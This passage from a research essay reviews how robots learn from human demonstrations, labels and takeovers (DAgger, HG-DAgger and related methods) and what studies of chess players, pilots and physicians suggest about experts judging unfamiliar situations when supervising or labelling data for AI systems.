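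In one simulation, a point-like robot had to reach a target in a space where it became four times as heavy in one corner. The supervisor gave the right force everywhere, but the learner could represent only a single linear rule, and the heavy corner needed a different rule from the rest of the space. Demonstrations never entered that corner, and cloning them matched the supervisor's performance. DAgger sent the robot into the corner, tried to fit one rule to both regions, and failed in results averaged over 200 trials. This is the clearest evidence that hard recovery actions can cause failure by themselves, because the supervisor labelled them correctly.

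Further simulations suggest that the advantage of labelling over demonstration depends on the learner. On 100 random grids of 15 × 15 squares, a robot had to reach a goal while avoiding penalty squares, and a program acting as supervisor supplied perfect labels. With a simple linear learner, labelling the robot's own runs worked better than demonstrating the task, though neither method matched the supervisor's performance. With large decision trees, which can represent far more complex policies, both methods reached the supervisor's level at the same rate.

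Laskey and colleagues then replaced 30% of the labels with random ones. Both methods needed more data, but both reached the supervisor's level at a similar rate. If the random labels were drawn evenly from the five possible moves, the right move still came up 76% of the time and each wrong one only 6%, so a majority vote in any square would soon be correct. There are only 225 squares, and the robot visits many of them repeatedly. Human label errors are probably harder to outvote, because some are systematic and a camera image of a cluttered table hardly ever repeats. The simulation also added the same noise for both methods and in all squares, whereas the concern about people is that their labels get worse specifically when the learner is in control and in trouble.

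The students' robot used a deep neural network, so an overly simple learner probably doesn't explain its 40% result. On the grids, a flexible learner trained on perfect labels showed no such gap. Poor labels are a more plausible cause, but 60 trajectories is also very little data for learning complicated recoveries.

### Later experiments with people

The closest thing to a replication had a different result. In *MIND MELD* (Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues, 2022), 42 people taught simulated cars to reach a large orange ball without hitting obstacles. Each person taught one car by driving it and another by labelling, which meant turning the steering wheel to correct the car while it drove itself. On average, the cars taught by labelling stopped 24.8 units from the ball and those taught by driving stopped 28.2 units away, a statistically significant difference. Neither method worked well,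 and some cars taught by each method never reached the ball.

The task and the robot were different, so this does not overturn the earlier finding, but it shows that demonstrating does not always have an advantage. It may matter that Schrum's participants used the same steering wheel for both kinds of teaching, and that steering a car is a more familiar skill than pushing blocks with a robot arm.

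Schrum and colleagues also compared the labels with the correct steering, as computed by a planning program. Everyone corrected the same staged drives, some successful and some not. People turned the wheel too far or not far enough, and too early or too late, and each person's errors were fairly consistent. Software that had learned these habits from 76 other people brought a new person's labels 37.6% closer to the correct ones. Cars trained on the adjusted labels stopped 20.4 units from the ball and reached it 2.1 times as often as cars trained on the raw labels. The improvement tended to be larger for people who labelled late. Because the same people taught both kinds of car, this is good evidence that label errors reduce performance and that many of them are systematic.

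The same group ran a smaller pilot with 34 people, reported in *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings* (Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay, 2021). They suspected that regular drivers would find the labelling especially counter-intuitive, because the car ignores the wheel, but they found no significant link between driving experience and labelling style. This is limited evidence about the effect of experience, because the sample is small and years of driving are not the same as experience of the particular positions a badly trained car gets into.

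In Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay's *Reciprocal MIND MELD* (2023), people who received feedback on their teaching improved the size and timing of their labels, and the robot then learned new tasks better. At least some labelling error therefore seems to come from inexperience with labelling, which a person can remedy without visiting the states the learner reaches.

In a puzzle, a move is either right or wrong, and its size and timing hardly matter. In *A User Study on Learning from Human Demonstration*, Packard and Ontañón (2018) had 20 people teach a program to solve a puzzle. Before teaching, each person had to solve three puzzles in a row without a wrong move. In their version of DAgger, people named a move for every position but did not always see it made. The program learned faster from limited data when people took over in positions unlike its training data and played until the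 positions were familiar to it again. The two methods collected data in different positions, so better labels are only one possible reason for the faster learning. Packard and Ontañón did not test labelling whole recordings afterwards, which they thought unrealistic to expect of people.

Labels on the learner's own states can be very valuable when they come from a program, which does not depend on feedback or get worse at judging size. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) compared these labels with the program's demonstrations, using 26,373 labels of each kind. The robot trained on demonstrations retrieved the object 66.7% of the time, while the one trained with labels from the learner's own states retrieved it 87.8% of the time. Even with 111,555 labels, demonstrations alone reached only 78.8%. The students working with the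 robot arm got the opposite result from equal numbers of trajectories. The tasks are too different for the contrast to measure human error, but it does suggest that the choice of states did not hold the students' robots back.

No human study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied how familiar the states are while holding everything else constant. In *BlenDAgger* (2026), for example, 14 people with almost no experience of robot arms corrected a robot by two methods, one of which blended their commands with the robot's. Each person worked with an early and a later version of the robot's policy. The two versions may well have got into different kinds of trouble, but the study compared the correction methods, and its questionnaire asked about matters such as smoothness and whether people knew when to correct. The effect of unfamiliarity on human action labels therefore remains unmeasured, and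 the evidence usually given for it is about the effect of not being in control.

Researchers have found ways to ask people for fewer retrospective labels. *Old Experience, New Lessons* (Li, Della Santina and Kober, 2026) leaves the relabelling to the learner. Later versions of the policy, which have learned from more human corrections, propose new actions for old recordings, and the method keeps a proposal only if several versions roughly agree on it. Because these versions may all share the same mistake, the learner may choose any action at least as close to the proposal as the robot's original action was. On a tomato-picking robot, this raised success from 40% to 80% with the same human feedback.

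That feedback came from interventions, which *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* (2023) describes as more intuitive for people than labelling in hindsight. The supervisor sees the effect of every command, but has to recognise when to step in.

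## Supervisors who take over when something looks wrong

Kelly and colleagues designed HG-DAgger, short for human-gated DAgger, so that people never have to label behaviour they are not controlling. It works as follows:

1. The supervisor does the task, and a first learner trains on the recordings.
2. The learner acts on its own while the supervisor watches.
3. On judging that the learner has entered an unsafe state, the supervisor takes control and steers back to a safe one.
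4. The system adds only the supervisor's actions during this recovery to the training data.
5. The supervisor hands back control, and the learner carries on.
6. After a set number of runs, a new learner trains on the recoveries together with all the earlier data.

A gating rule determines who is in control. If P is the set of states that the supervisor considers safe, g(x) is 1 when state x lies outside P and 0 when it lies inside, and the system carries out

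g(x) × supervisor's action + (1 − g(x)) × learner's action

The supervisor therefore has sole control throughout a recovery, whereas DAgger may switch control at every step. This restores the feedback that retrospective labelling lacks. But P exists only in the supervisor's mind, and the method does not check it.

HG-DAgger also estimates where the finished learner is likely to fail. The learner consists of several neural networks, and its "doubt" in a state measures how much their outputs disagree. With v₁ and v₂ as the variances of the networks' steering and speed commands,

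doubt = √(v₁² + v₂²)

The system logs the learner's doubt at every takeover. The threshold τ is the average of the last quarter of the log, because by then the learner resembles the fully trained one. Kelly and colleagues used τ only to assess the learner after training, not to decide whether the human or the learner drove.

Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a one-way, two-lane road with stationary cars about 30 metres apart. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than cloning or DAgger. The trained car had 0.6 collisions per kilometre when it started in states with doubt below the threshold τ, and 7.5 when it started above it. They also tested each method in a real car among simulated obstacles, for roughly a kilometre. The cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times, the DAgger policy did each once, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. Kelly and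 colleagues caution that they had too little data from the vehicle for firm statistical conclusions, and treat the result as a reason for further tests. Even a car that averages one collision per kilometre would have none in about 37% of one-kilometre drives.

### Recognising trouble and getting out of it

In a footnote, Kelly and colleagues say that HG-DAgger does not suit domains where the expert cannot quickly identify and react to unsafe situations. This seriously limits its use in unfamiliar states. Any driver can see that a car is about to leave the road, but a supervisor who has never been in a state may not know whether it belongs in P. If they don't step in, the method records nothing there and the learner gets no correction. If they do, they have to recover from a position they would not have got into themselves. The drone pilot, given full control in front of a tree trunk, would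 see the drone respond but might still not know how hard it can turn at that distance.

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) measured how good such recoveries are. Eight people with experience of remote-controlling robots each supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks while it learned, producing about 2,000 runs. The researchers used a separately trained policy as the standard of good performance, and estimated from it how many steps from the goal the robot would be after any action. They divided this estimate by the estimate for the best action, so a perfect action scores 1 and worse actions score higher. Human demonstrations averaged 1.91 and interventions 3.16. In 30% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from the goal than when the person stepped in. The human action was better than the robot's own in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant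 and the task.

These people could see the robot respond, so missing feedback doesn't explain the gap between interventions and demonstrations. The gap could exist because recovery actions are harder, because the people had little experience with those states, or because they had to take over a movement that someone else began. The scores also depend on the reference policy, which may be unreliable in positions it rarely visits. Still, the result undermines the common assumption that a correction shows the learner what it should have done.

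Taking over can also be physically awkward. *ROVE* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, cites earlier work in which the robot jerked and then performed worse because its posture didn't match the operator's at the moment of takeover. *ROVE* therefore treats human interventions as a mixture of good and bad.

### What the timing of a takeover reveals

HG-DAgger ignores everything that happens before a takeover. A learner could therefore drift off the road again and again, copy the recovery perfectly each time, and have no training error. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, prove that this can happen and propose to learn from the timing as well. Their method gives each action a a score Q(s, a) in state s, where higher is worse, and sets a cut-off B:

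- While the supervisor leaves the learner alone, its actions count as good enough, so Q(s, a) ≤ B.
- Just before a takeover, its actions count as bad, so Q(s, a) > B.
- During the recovery, the supervisor's action must score lower than every alternative.

They tested this on a one-tenth-scale robot car and counted the 15 steps before each takeover, about three metres of driving, as bad. HG-DAgger learned to take a right turn without collisions from 223 samples of human control, while the new method needed 311. But HG-DAgger had learned mostly from emergency swerves, and its steering was nearly twice as jerky as the human driver's. The new method's steering was only about a fifth jerkier than the driver's.

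The method counts a supervisor's silence as approval, so it scores trouble the supervisor doesn't recognise as good enough. Spencer and colleagues asked their human supervisor to intervene as consistently as possible. In another experiment, using a racing game, they replaced the supervisor with a neural network that often gave very different scores to scenes that looked alike. The learner improved quickly at first, then stopped improving. Spencer and colleagues suggest that a novice might have the same effect, and even an expert may be close to a novice in situations they have never been in.

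Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, give a more detailed account of why people step in. Someone watching a robot move towards a glass jar at the edge of a worktop is likely to intervene, but less so if the jar is plastic. In their model,

P(takeover) = Φ(value of own action − expected value of robot's action − c)

where c is the effort of taking over and Φ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The person has to predict the robot's action, because the robot does not announce it. Suppose c is 1. If the person's action is worth 3 more than the one they expect, they intervene with probability Φ(2), or 98%. If they expect the robot to do just as well, the probability is Φ(−1), or 16%. The software estimates the person's policy and their expectations of the robot together, from moments with and without interventions.

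A real robot arm trained this way fit a block through a matching hole 80% of the time after four rounds of three runs each, while rival methods made little progress. In a study with 10 people, the model predicted takeovers better than a neural network trained only to predict them. However, Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that the person has an accurate idea of what the robot will do, and they treat the person as an expert whose choices are merely noisy. They also acknowledge that the model doesn't account for people waiting to see whether the robot recovers.

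Supervisors often seem to wait until a robot stops making progress before they take over. When Teegavarapu's participants took over, the robot's current action was about as good as at other times, but its progress had stalled or reversed over the preceding steps. A rule based on stalled progress identified 61% of the time steps with interventions, compared with 45% for a rule based on bad individual actions. But fewer than one in five of the better rule's alarms were correct, so the timing of a takeover is weak evidence about any particular action.

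*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) reports on how people supervised a robot exploring an area. Novices waited for clear signs of trouble, such as the robot stopping, which is easy to spot without much expertise. Experienced operators let the robot work for longer and stepped in when they detected inefficiency or failure. If evaluators in unfamiliar situations behave like these novices, they may miss problems that look like progress, such as a robot moving smoothly in the wrong direction.

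### Takeovers that come too late

Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, model delay as tolerance for accumulated error. The supervisor steps in at time t when the cost of the learner's recent actions exceeds a threshold α:

c(t − w) + … + c(t) > α

where c(i) is the cost of the action at step i and w is how far back the supervisor looks. An attentive supervisor has a low α. A distracted or trusting one has a high α and reacts only once errors have piled up, though a single grave error can cross any threshold at once. In their example, a supervisor who always waits until a robot is about to hit a tree teaches it to avoid trees, but not to stay on the path.

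The human supervisors sometimes failed to react in time. At other times they saw a mistake developing and waited to see whether the learner would recover, and in some cases they took over too late to prevent a crash. After each intervention they rated the delay from 1, for a minor mistake, to 4, for a crash that had happened or could no longer be avoided. The researchers' method, LfDI, uses these ratings to work out which behaviour was bad. A stretch of driving that leads to a takeover at one threshold must have been worse than a stretch that leads to none at the same or a lower threshold.

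Zhu and colleagues compared methods on three simulated driving tasks with human supervisors. The table gives the share of test runs that ended early because the car collided or left the proper roadway.

| | Highway | Roundabout | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 85% | 36% | 45% |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 100% | 30% | 44% |
| LfDI | 34% | 24% | 40% |

On the highway, the cars trained by Expert Intervention Learning drove fastest and never completed a run. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to late takeovers, which led the method to count risky driving as approved. LfDI had the additional advantage of learning from unsupervised runs. Without those runs, its highway figure rose to 50%, still well below the others.

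To isolate the effect of delay, they used a simulated humanoid body. It was too difficult for people to control, so a trained policy acted as the expert, and an algorithm decided when the policy took over. HG-DAgger received the same amount of expert data at each level of delay. Its average reward was 4,165 with low delay, 3,714 with average delay and 3,343 with high delay, and runs ended early about three times as often with high delay as with low. This is good evidence that late intervention harms learning even when the expert is highly competent, but it does not show how much human lateness harms it. The harm could be greater, because a person who waits also has to start the recovery from a worse situation, further from the states they know.

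LfDI can correct for delays that supervisors know about. Zhu and colleagues assume that people generally know afterwards how late they intervened. Someone who never understood that a state was dangerous may not indicate the danger in their ratings either, unless a crash makes it obvious.

### Losing track while watching

Supervisors can also be slow to respond in situations they know well, because they have only been watching. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied it in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, using a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that gives advice, took over varying amounts of the work. When the system failed, people who were less aware of the situation took longer to decide what to do. Those who had kept more control lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris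 thought people most likely lost awareness because they had shifted from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) followed this up by testing 30 people on a simulated control task that included several automation failures. Automating the execution of decisions helped most while everything worked, but people who had not been executing the decisions themselves recovered worse when the automation failed. HG-DAgger divides the work in much the same way, with the learner carrying out the task until something goes wrong.

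The size of the effect is uncertain. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* notes that few studies had systematically compared degrees of automation and that their results were mixed. It uses the term "out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity" for the loss of manual skill and of awareness of the current situation. Awareness may return within seconds of taking control, and skill may return with practice, but someone who has never faced the situation has no earlier experience of it to recover. These problems can still occur together, as when an airline pilot has to take over from an autopilot during an unexpected event.

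Late reactions are common enough, even on ordinary roads, that engineers design around them. In *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026), 43 regular users of driver assistance drove a simulator in which software controlled the car's speed and they could correct it with the pedals. The software assumed that each correction was both late and exaggerated, so it moved the start of the correction earlier by half the correction's length, up to three seconds, and then averaged the result with its original plan. After a four-second press of the accelerator, for example, it would begin to speed up about two seconds earlier on the next drive. Drivers were more satisfied with this version and intervened less often. This supports the combined adjustment, but the study didn't directly measure how late people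 were, and the drivers were correcting the speed to suit their preferences rather than to avoid danger.

The supervisor's job may become harder as training succeeds. A better learner needs its supervisor to take over less often, so the supervisor gets less practice and may trust it more. The remaining failures may also be the least familiar ones.

### Learners that ask for help

Supervisors don't have to monitor a robot constantly if it can decide when to hand over control. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) bases this decision on novelty and risk. Novelty is the disagreement among several policies trained on different samples of the supervisor's recorded actions. Risk is 1 minus the estimated chance that the robot will complete the task from its current state. The supervisor sets a budget for handovers. If it is 1% of time steps, for example, the robot asks for help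 when either measure is in the top 1% of values for the states it has visited.

On a simulated task of threading a ring over a peg, the resulting robot succeeded in 73 of 100 trials without help, against 57 for HG-DAgger. But it also received about twice as many human actions per successful training run, so better timing may not fully explain the difference. On a real cable-routing task, it scored 12 out of 15 and HG-DAgger scored 10.

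ThriftyDAgger has a clearer advantage when one person supervises several robots. Ten people each supervised three simulated robots. With ThriftyDAgger, they played a memory game until a robot signalled for help, and the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average. With HG-DAgger, they had to watch all three robots continuously, and the average was 5.1.

Being called away from other work is also a burden on supervisors. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), an earlier method from the same group, accounts for the time a person needs to reach the controls and understand the situation. If each switch of control, to the person or back to the robot, takes as long as five actions, ten takeovers of two actions each take 10 × (2 × 5 + 2) = 120 units of time. Two takeovers of ten actions each provide the same amount of instruction in 40. LazyDAgger therefore keeps the person in control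 until the robot's proposed actions closely match theirs, which also gives the person longer to regain awareness of the situation.

These triggers measure how unfamiliar a state is to the learner, not to the supervisor. Early in training, novel states may well be unfamiliar to both, in which case the robot requests help where the supervisor is least prepared to give it. Later, a state can stop counting as novel while it is still unfamiliar to the supervisor. This happens when the supervisor gives the same bad correction several times and the policies learn to agree on it.

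The risk trigger may still fire there if the robot keeps failing, but it estimates only whether the robot will succeed, not whether the person would do better. Hoque and colleagues warn that human feedback may be unreliable in states far from those the supervisor would visit. They address this by letting the person take control, which provides feedback but not experience.

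## How experts perform on unfamiliar cases

A supervisor who takes control of a robot in an unfamiliar state sees the effect of each command but still has to think of a good one. Experts can usually do this immediately because they have met similar situations before. Psychologists have studied how this ability works and how well experts perform when a case differs from those they learned on. Their experiments mostly test people doing a task, not judging how someone else does it, but some vary how familiar the case is, which the studies of robot supervisors did not.

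### Intuition as recognition

In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues studied how commanders at fires make good decisions without time to compare options. The researchers expected the commanders to weigh up two options, but they usually thought of only one. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describe the explanation that came out of this work, the recognition-primed decision model:

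1. The commander recognises the situation as a familiar type, which brings a plausible action to mind.
2. The commander imagines carrying out that action here, to see whether it would work.
3. If it would, the commander goes ahead. If it has a flaw, the commander tries to adjust it.
4. If it resists adjustment, the commander imagines the next most plausible action, and stops at the first acceptable one.

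The first step relies on many remembered patterns. Chess masters can, by one estimate, recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces, and strong players take about ten years to learn that many. The second step also relies on experience, because the commander has to know how flames spread through a building and what a house looks like before it collapses. Kahneman and Klein adopt the definition of Herbert Simon, who studied chess players. He defined intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition", in which a cue in the situation gives the expert access to information in memory, and that information provides the answer.

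If this is right, an unfamiliar state can cause trouble in two ways. It may bring nothing to mind, which at least gives the expert a chance to notice the problem. Or it may look enough like a familiar state to bring the wrong action to mind. For example, nurses in intensive care for newborns could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests did, and a few of the signs they relied on were the opposite of the signs in adults. A nurse who had only treated adults might mistake an infected baby for a healthy one, and do the same with the next. An evaluator who repeated a mistake like this when labelling data to train an AI system would introduce a systematic error into the labels.

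### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting flaws in intuitive judgement, and Klein had spent his finding ways to make use of experts' intuition. They expected to disagree but settled on two conditions for trusting it:

- **Valid cues.** The environment contains stable relationships between things a person can observe and what happens next, or what an action will achieve.
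- **An opportunity to learn them.** The person has had long practice, with feedback that is quick and clear.

Experience can improve judgement in poker despite the luck involved, because good bets reliably improve a player's chances. Share prices and long-range political events lack such regularity, so experience does not help people forecast them. Feedback can also mislead, as it did for an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid and checked by feeling their tongues. His predictions came true because he did not wash his hands between patients and was infecting them himself.

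In an unfamiliar state, often only the second condition fails. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters in a skyscraper whose structural supports have unexpectedly lost some of their heat shielding. Fire still behaves regularly there, but the firefighters have had no chance to learn how. The drone pilot facing a tree trunk is in a similar position. This is fairly hopeful, since practice can supply what is missing. Practice will help less for the railway manager with the new kind of timetable, who may wait months or years to find out how well it worked.

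The conditions apply to tasks rather than to people, so the same professional can be expert at one part of a job and poor at another. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. Auditors who are good at checking accounts receivable may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Similarly, a pilot may be an expert at avoiding trees but close to a novice at getting away from one, and years of flying would not reveal the difference.

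Kahneman and Klein had different experts in mind. Klein was thinking of people who always do the same task and occasionally meet a strange case. Part of their skill is noticing that the case is strange, as when a physician realises that a patient's symptoms fit no familiar category and starts deliberately searching for the diagnosis. Kahneman was thinking of professionals who apply knowledge that works well in one task to a different one. A financial analyst who is good at predicting whether a company will do well may also feel able to judge whether its shares are cheap, which is a different question. Such professionals get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgements but little on their long-term ones, so their confidence goes uncorrected.

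The experts in Klein's group seem less prone to overconfidence. Engineers and weather forecasters typically decline to answer questions outside their field, perhaps because their mistakes have direct consequences. Evaluators of AI systems may resemble either group. A driver watching a car drift towards a ditch has much in common with Klein's experts, while a programmer who can tell whether code runs correctly but has to judge whether it will be easy to maintain in five years is closer to Kahneman's.

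### How far chess players fall

Chess is a convenient place to measure the loss, because ratings put every player on one scale. The standard deviation is 200 points, and a player rated d points above an opponent can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of the points between them. That comes to 76% for an advantage of one standard deviation and 97% for three.

Tournament chess players specialise in particular openings, so researchers can give them problems from inside and outside their specialism while their general skill stays the same. In *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving* (2009), experts working inside their specialism performed about as well as players one standard deviation stronger. In unfamiliar positions, they considered more options but explored them less deeply than in familiar ones. The loss in performance outside their specialism was moderate,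 but the unfamiliarity was mild, since the players knew the rules and had surely met other people's openings.

Chess experts can do worse when a position looks familiar. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, gave 34 experts a position with two ways to force checkmate. One was the smothered mate, a five-move sequence that every young player learns. The other took only three moves but was less well known. The experts had unlimited time and were told to find the shortest win. All six grandmasters found it, but only three of the six international masters, two of the 11 masters and none of the 11 candidate masters did.

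All the players who missed the shorter, three-move win found it once Bilalić and colleagues moved one piece so that the smothered mate no longer worked. In the original position, everyone noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter. Those who failed typically searched for eight or nine seconds, about as long as those who succeeded. But they already had a solution that worked, and nothing in the position indicated that a better one existed.

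To measure the loss, Bilalić and colleagues compared these experts with players about three standard deviations weaker, who saw only the version without the familiar solution. They repeated the comparison with four more ordinary positions, giving players five minutes to find the best move. The table shows the share who found the better solution, with the experts' figure first. In the second experiment, the top group also included grandmasters.

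| Experts, familiar solution present | Weaker players, familiar solution removed | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| International masters | Class A | 50% / 63% | 92% / 91% |
| Masters | Class B | 18% / 13% | 69% / 66% |
| Candidate masters | Class C | 0% / 0% | 35% / 47% |

The familiar solution reduced experts' performance by about three standard deviations of skill, though this figure is rough because the groups had only 6 to 12 people. The effect is smaller in more skilled players and depends on how hard the better solution is to see. In a fifth, easier position, none of the experts got stuck on the familiar solution. Missing the better solution also mattered little in practice in the first experiment, because the smothered mate still won the game. Similarly, an evaluator who labels a driver's second-best action as correct does little harm, unless the usual action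 is dangerous in that situation.

These results count against the idea that experts are too inflexible to handle anything new. Bilalić and colleagues cite a study of bridge in which deep changes to the rules disrupted experts more than novices, though the experts still played the altered game better.

Chess positions with the pieces shuffled at random are about as unfamiliar as a case can get, but stronger players still tend to recall them better. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, combined 28 samples from chess, music, programming and other fields. The correlation between expertise and recall of scrambled material was 0.41, or 0.29 after a correction for unpublished weak results, so expertise accounts for 17% or 8% of the variation in recall, respectively. Sala and Gobet attribute the advantage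 to familiar groups of pieces that turn up by chance, which experts recognise more often.

Expertise therefore still helps, at least with memory, when most of the usual structure is gone. This does not establish whether experts would also choose good moves in shuffled chess positions. AI systems usually get into states that are less strange than a shuffled chessboard.

### Emergencies that do not follow the script

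Pilots practise emergencies repeatedly in simulators, so studying them can test whether practice in one form of a situation carries over to another. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes an experiment by Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams. They tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots on emergencies such as a stall or an engine failure. All 18 responded correctly when the emergency unfolded as it does in training, but they often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies came in a form they had not practised.

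The pilots knew the procedures, since they had just carried them out. Geven attributes their trouble to ordinary drills, which don't teach pilots to recognise an emergency in the many forms it can take. That fits Klein's model, in which everything depends on the first step, recognising the situation. But the unpractised versions also surprised the pilots, and surprise is disruptive in itself. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, warns that startled pilots may drop well-learned procedures and do the first thing that comes to mind. The experiment does not show how much of the trouble came from failing to recognise the emergency and how much from surprise.

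An evaluator supervising a robot may be as startled as a pilot when they have to grab the controls. Someone labelling a recording at a third of its real speed will not be startled, but may still fail to recognise what is happening.

### Understanding why a method works

Pilots cannot practise for every emergency. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022), in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, argue that modern aircraft can get into too many states for checklists to cover them all. They also expect the remaining surprises to become rarer and more unusual as automation improves, and conclude that pilots will have to adapt.

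In the 1980s the psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki distinguished two kinds of expert. Routine experts carry out familiar procedures quickly and accurately. Adaptive experts also understand why the procedures work, so they can change them when conditions change. If evaluators can become adaptive experts, they may label AI behaviour well in situations they have never been in.

A flight simulator experiment at Delft University of Technology gives some support to this idea. Twenty airline pilots practised in a light twin-propeller aircraft, a type few of them knew well. When one engine loses power, the other makes the aircraft swing and roll. The pilot can counter this with the control surfaces, but these become less effective as the aircraft slows, and below about 80 knots they cannot counter it if the working engine is at high power.

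All the pilots made 14 practice runs with engine and rudder failures, about half an hour of flying. Ten of them knew in advance which failure was coming and repeated it several times in a row. The other ten practised the failures in mixed order, with changes in the wind and in the timing and side of the failure, and did not know the first time what would go wrong. This group took longer to identify most of the failures during practice.

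The pilots then had an unexpected failure on a flight from a different airport. The right engine gradually lost more than half its power, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. None of the pilots had practised landing in that condition. Nine of the ten pilots with unpredictable training landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable training. Four of the other eight pilots with predictable training lost control in the air. Three pilots in the predictable group had reacted to the loss of control by adding power, which made it worse. As the aircraft slowed to 80 knots, pilots with predictable training had the good engine at 56% of full throttle on average, compared with 19% for those with unpredictable training.

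The pilots with unpredictable training also rated the failures as easier to understand (3.95 out of 5, compared with 3.10 for the other group). They may have worked out the principle that connects speed, power and control, and applied it to a situation they had not seen, but the experiment did not directly test whether they knew the principle. Varied practice may instead have given them more patterns to recognise. Three of them had lost control during practice, so they had some experience of the state that the other group struggled with, but the difference in landings remained significant when those three were excluded.

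The benefit was specific to the principle they had practised. A separate test used false airspeed readings, a problem unrelated to uneven power. The two groups took about equally long to identify it and found it about equally hard to understand. The chess research on specialisation similarly concludes that a search for general problem-solving strategies to teach to future experts is unlikely to succeed. People seem able to prepare for a type of unfamiliar situation if someone knows roughly which type it will be. The experiment was small, and the test followed soon after practice, so it could not show how long the benefit lasts.

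### Confidence on hard cases

Poor labels would do less harm if evaluators knew which of their labels were poor. Knowing this depends on calibration, which is how closely a person's confidence matches how often they are right. A well-calibrated person who is 70% confident in each of 100 answers gets about 70 of them right.

*Bold and Wrong* discusses an experiment by Meyer and colleagues (2013), who asked 118 US physicians to diagnose two easier and two harder cases from written descriptions. The physicians diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases correctly but only 5.8% of the harder ones. Their average confidence fell only slightly, from 7.2 out of 10 on the easier cases to 6.4 on the harder ones. If 7.2 means "72% sure", they were overconfident by about 17 percentage points on the easier cases and 58 on the harder ones. They asked for reference materials more often on the harder cases, but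 generally did not ask for more tests or second opinions. The more confident they were, the fewer tests they requested.

Meyer and colleagues varied difficulty, which is related to unfamiliarity but distinct from it. Part of the gap could also come from the choice of cases. A rare disease that looks just like a common one will mislead nearly every physician, and few of them will have a reason to doubt themselves. An evaluator faces the same problem when an unfamiliar state resembles a familiar one.

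Trainee doctors show a similar pattern in a milder form. In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* (2023), interns got 65% of easy cases right and 40% of difficult ones, but their average confidence fell only from 6.3 to 5.4. Differences in confidence explained 18% of the variation in accuracy between interns on easy cases and 2% on difficult ones. On easy cases, that share was 6% without feedback and 22% with the more effective kind of feedback, but feedback made no difference on difficult cases. Giving evaluators extra feedback on ordinary cases may therefore make their confidence more informative only on easy cases, where this is least needed.

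In *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare*, Aiyer, Higham and Yeung reviewed 77 studies and found that clinicians' confidence was not well calibrated, however experienced they were. Some groups were overconfident and others underconfident. Experienced clinicians still seemed better at identifying complex cases and adjusting their confidence, and they were less likely to read neutral information as support for a diagnosis they already favoured.

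It is also unclear which part of experience helps. *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* (2019), a study of skin diseases, suggests that judging your own diagnosis takes the same knowledge as making it. However, Aiyer and colleagues cite a study in which medical students' calibration improved with years of education but not with their scores on tests of medical knowledge.

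Confidence can be informative in a narrow task. In *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience* (2025), participants with very different amounts of experience judged images of possible melanomas on the face. When they were highly confident, they were right between 76% and 80% of the time in every group. This does not conflict with the poor results on difficult cases, because the task was always of the same kind and the evidence was in plain view. It suggests that confidence is worth recording, but its meaning has to be checked separately for each kind of case.

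### Noticing that a case is odd

Klein's claim that experts recognise strange cases is compatible with these results. People notice that a case is odd by comparing it with remembered patterns, which experts are good at. But experts would have to know where their own answer came from to notice that it was wrong. Kahneman and Klein argue that people generally don't know this, because an intuition based on long experience feels the same as one based on a mental shortcut. Confidence tends to reflect how well the information fits together, even if the information is poor.

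Kahneman had experienced this as a young man in the Israeli army, where he interviewed candidates for officer training. He felt he got to know each one and could tell how they would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his predictions were almost worthless, but he still felt just as sure about the next candidate.

In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* (2021), hospital residents seem to have sensed which cases were difficult but made little use of this. They rated the cases they got wrong as more complex and said these took more effort. But they wanted to consult further resources in 68% of the cases they got wrong and 59% of those they got right, which was not a statistically significant difference. If evaluators are similar, asking "Is this situation unusual?" may identify bad labels better than asking "Are you sure?". Neither question will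 help if the situation looks ordinary, as the position with the smothered mate did.

### From doing a task to judging it

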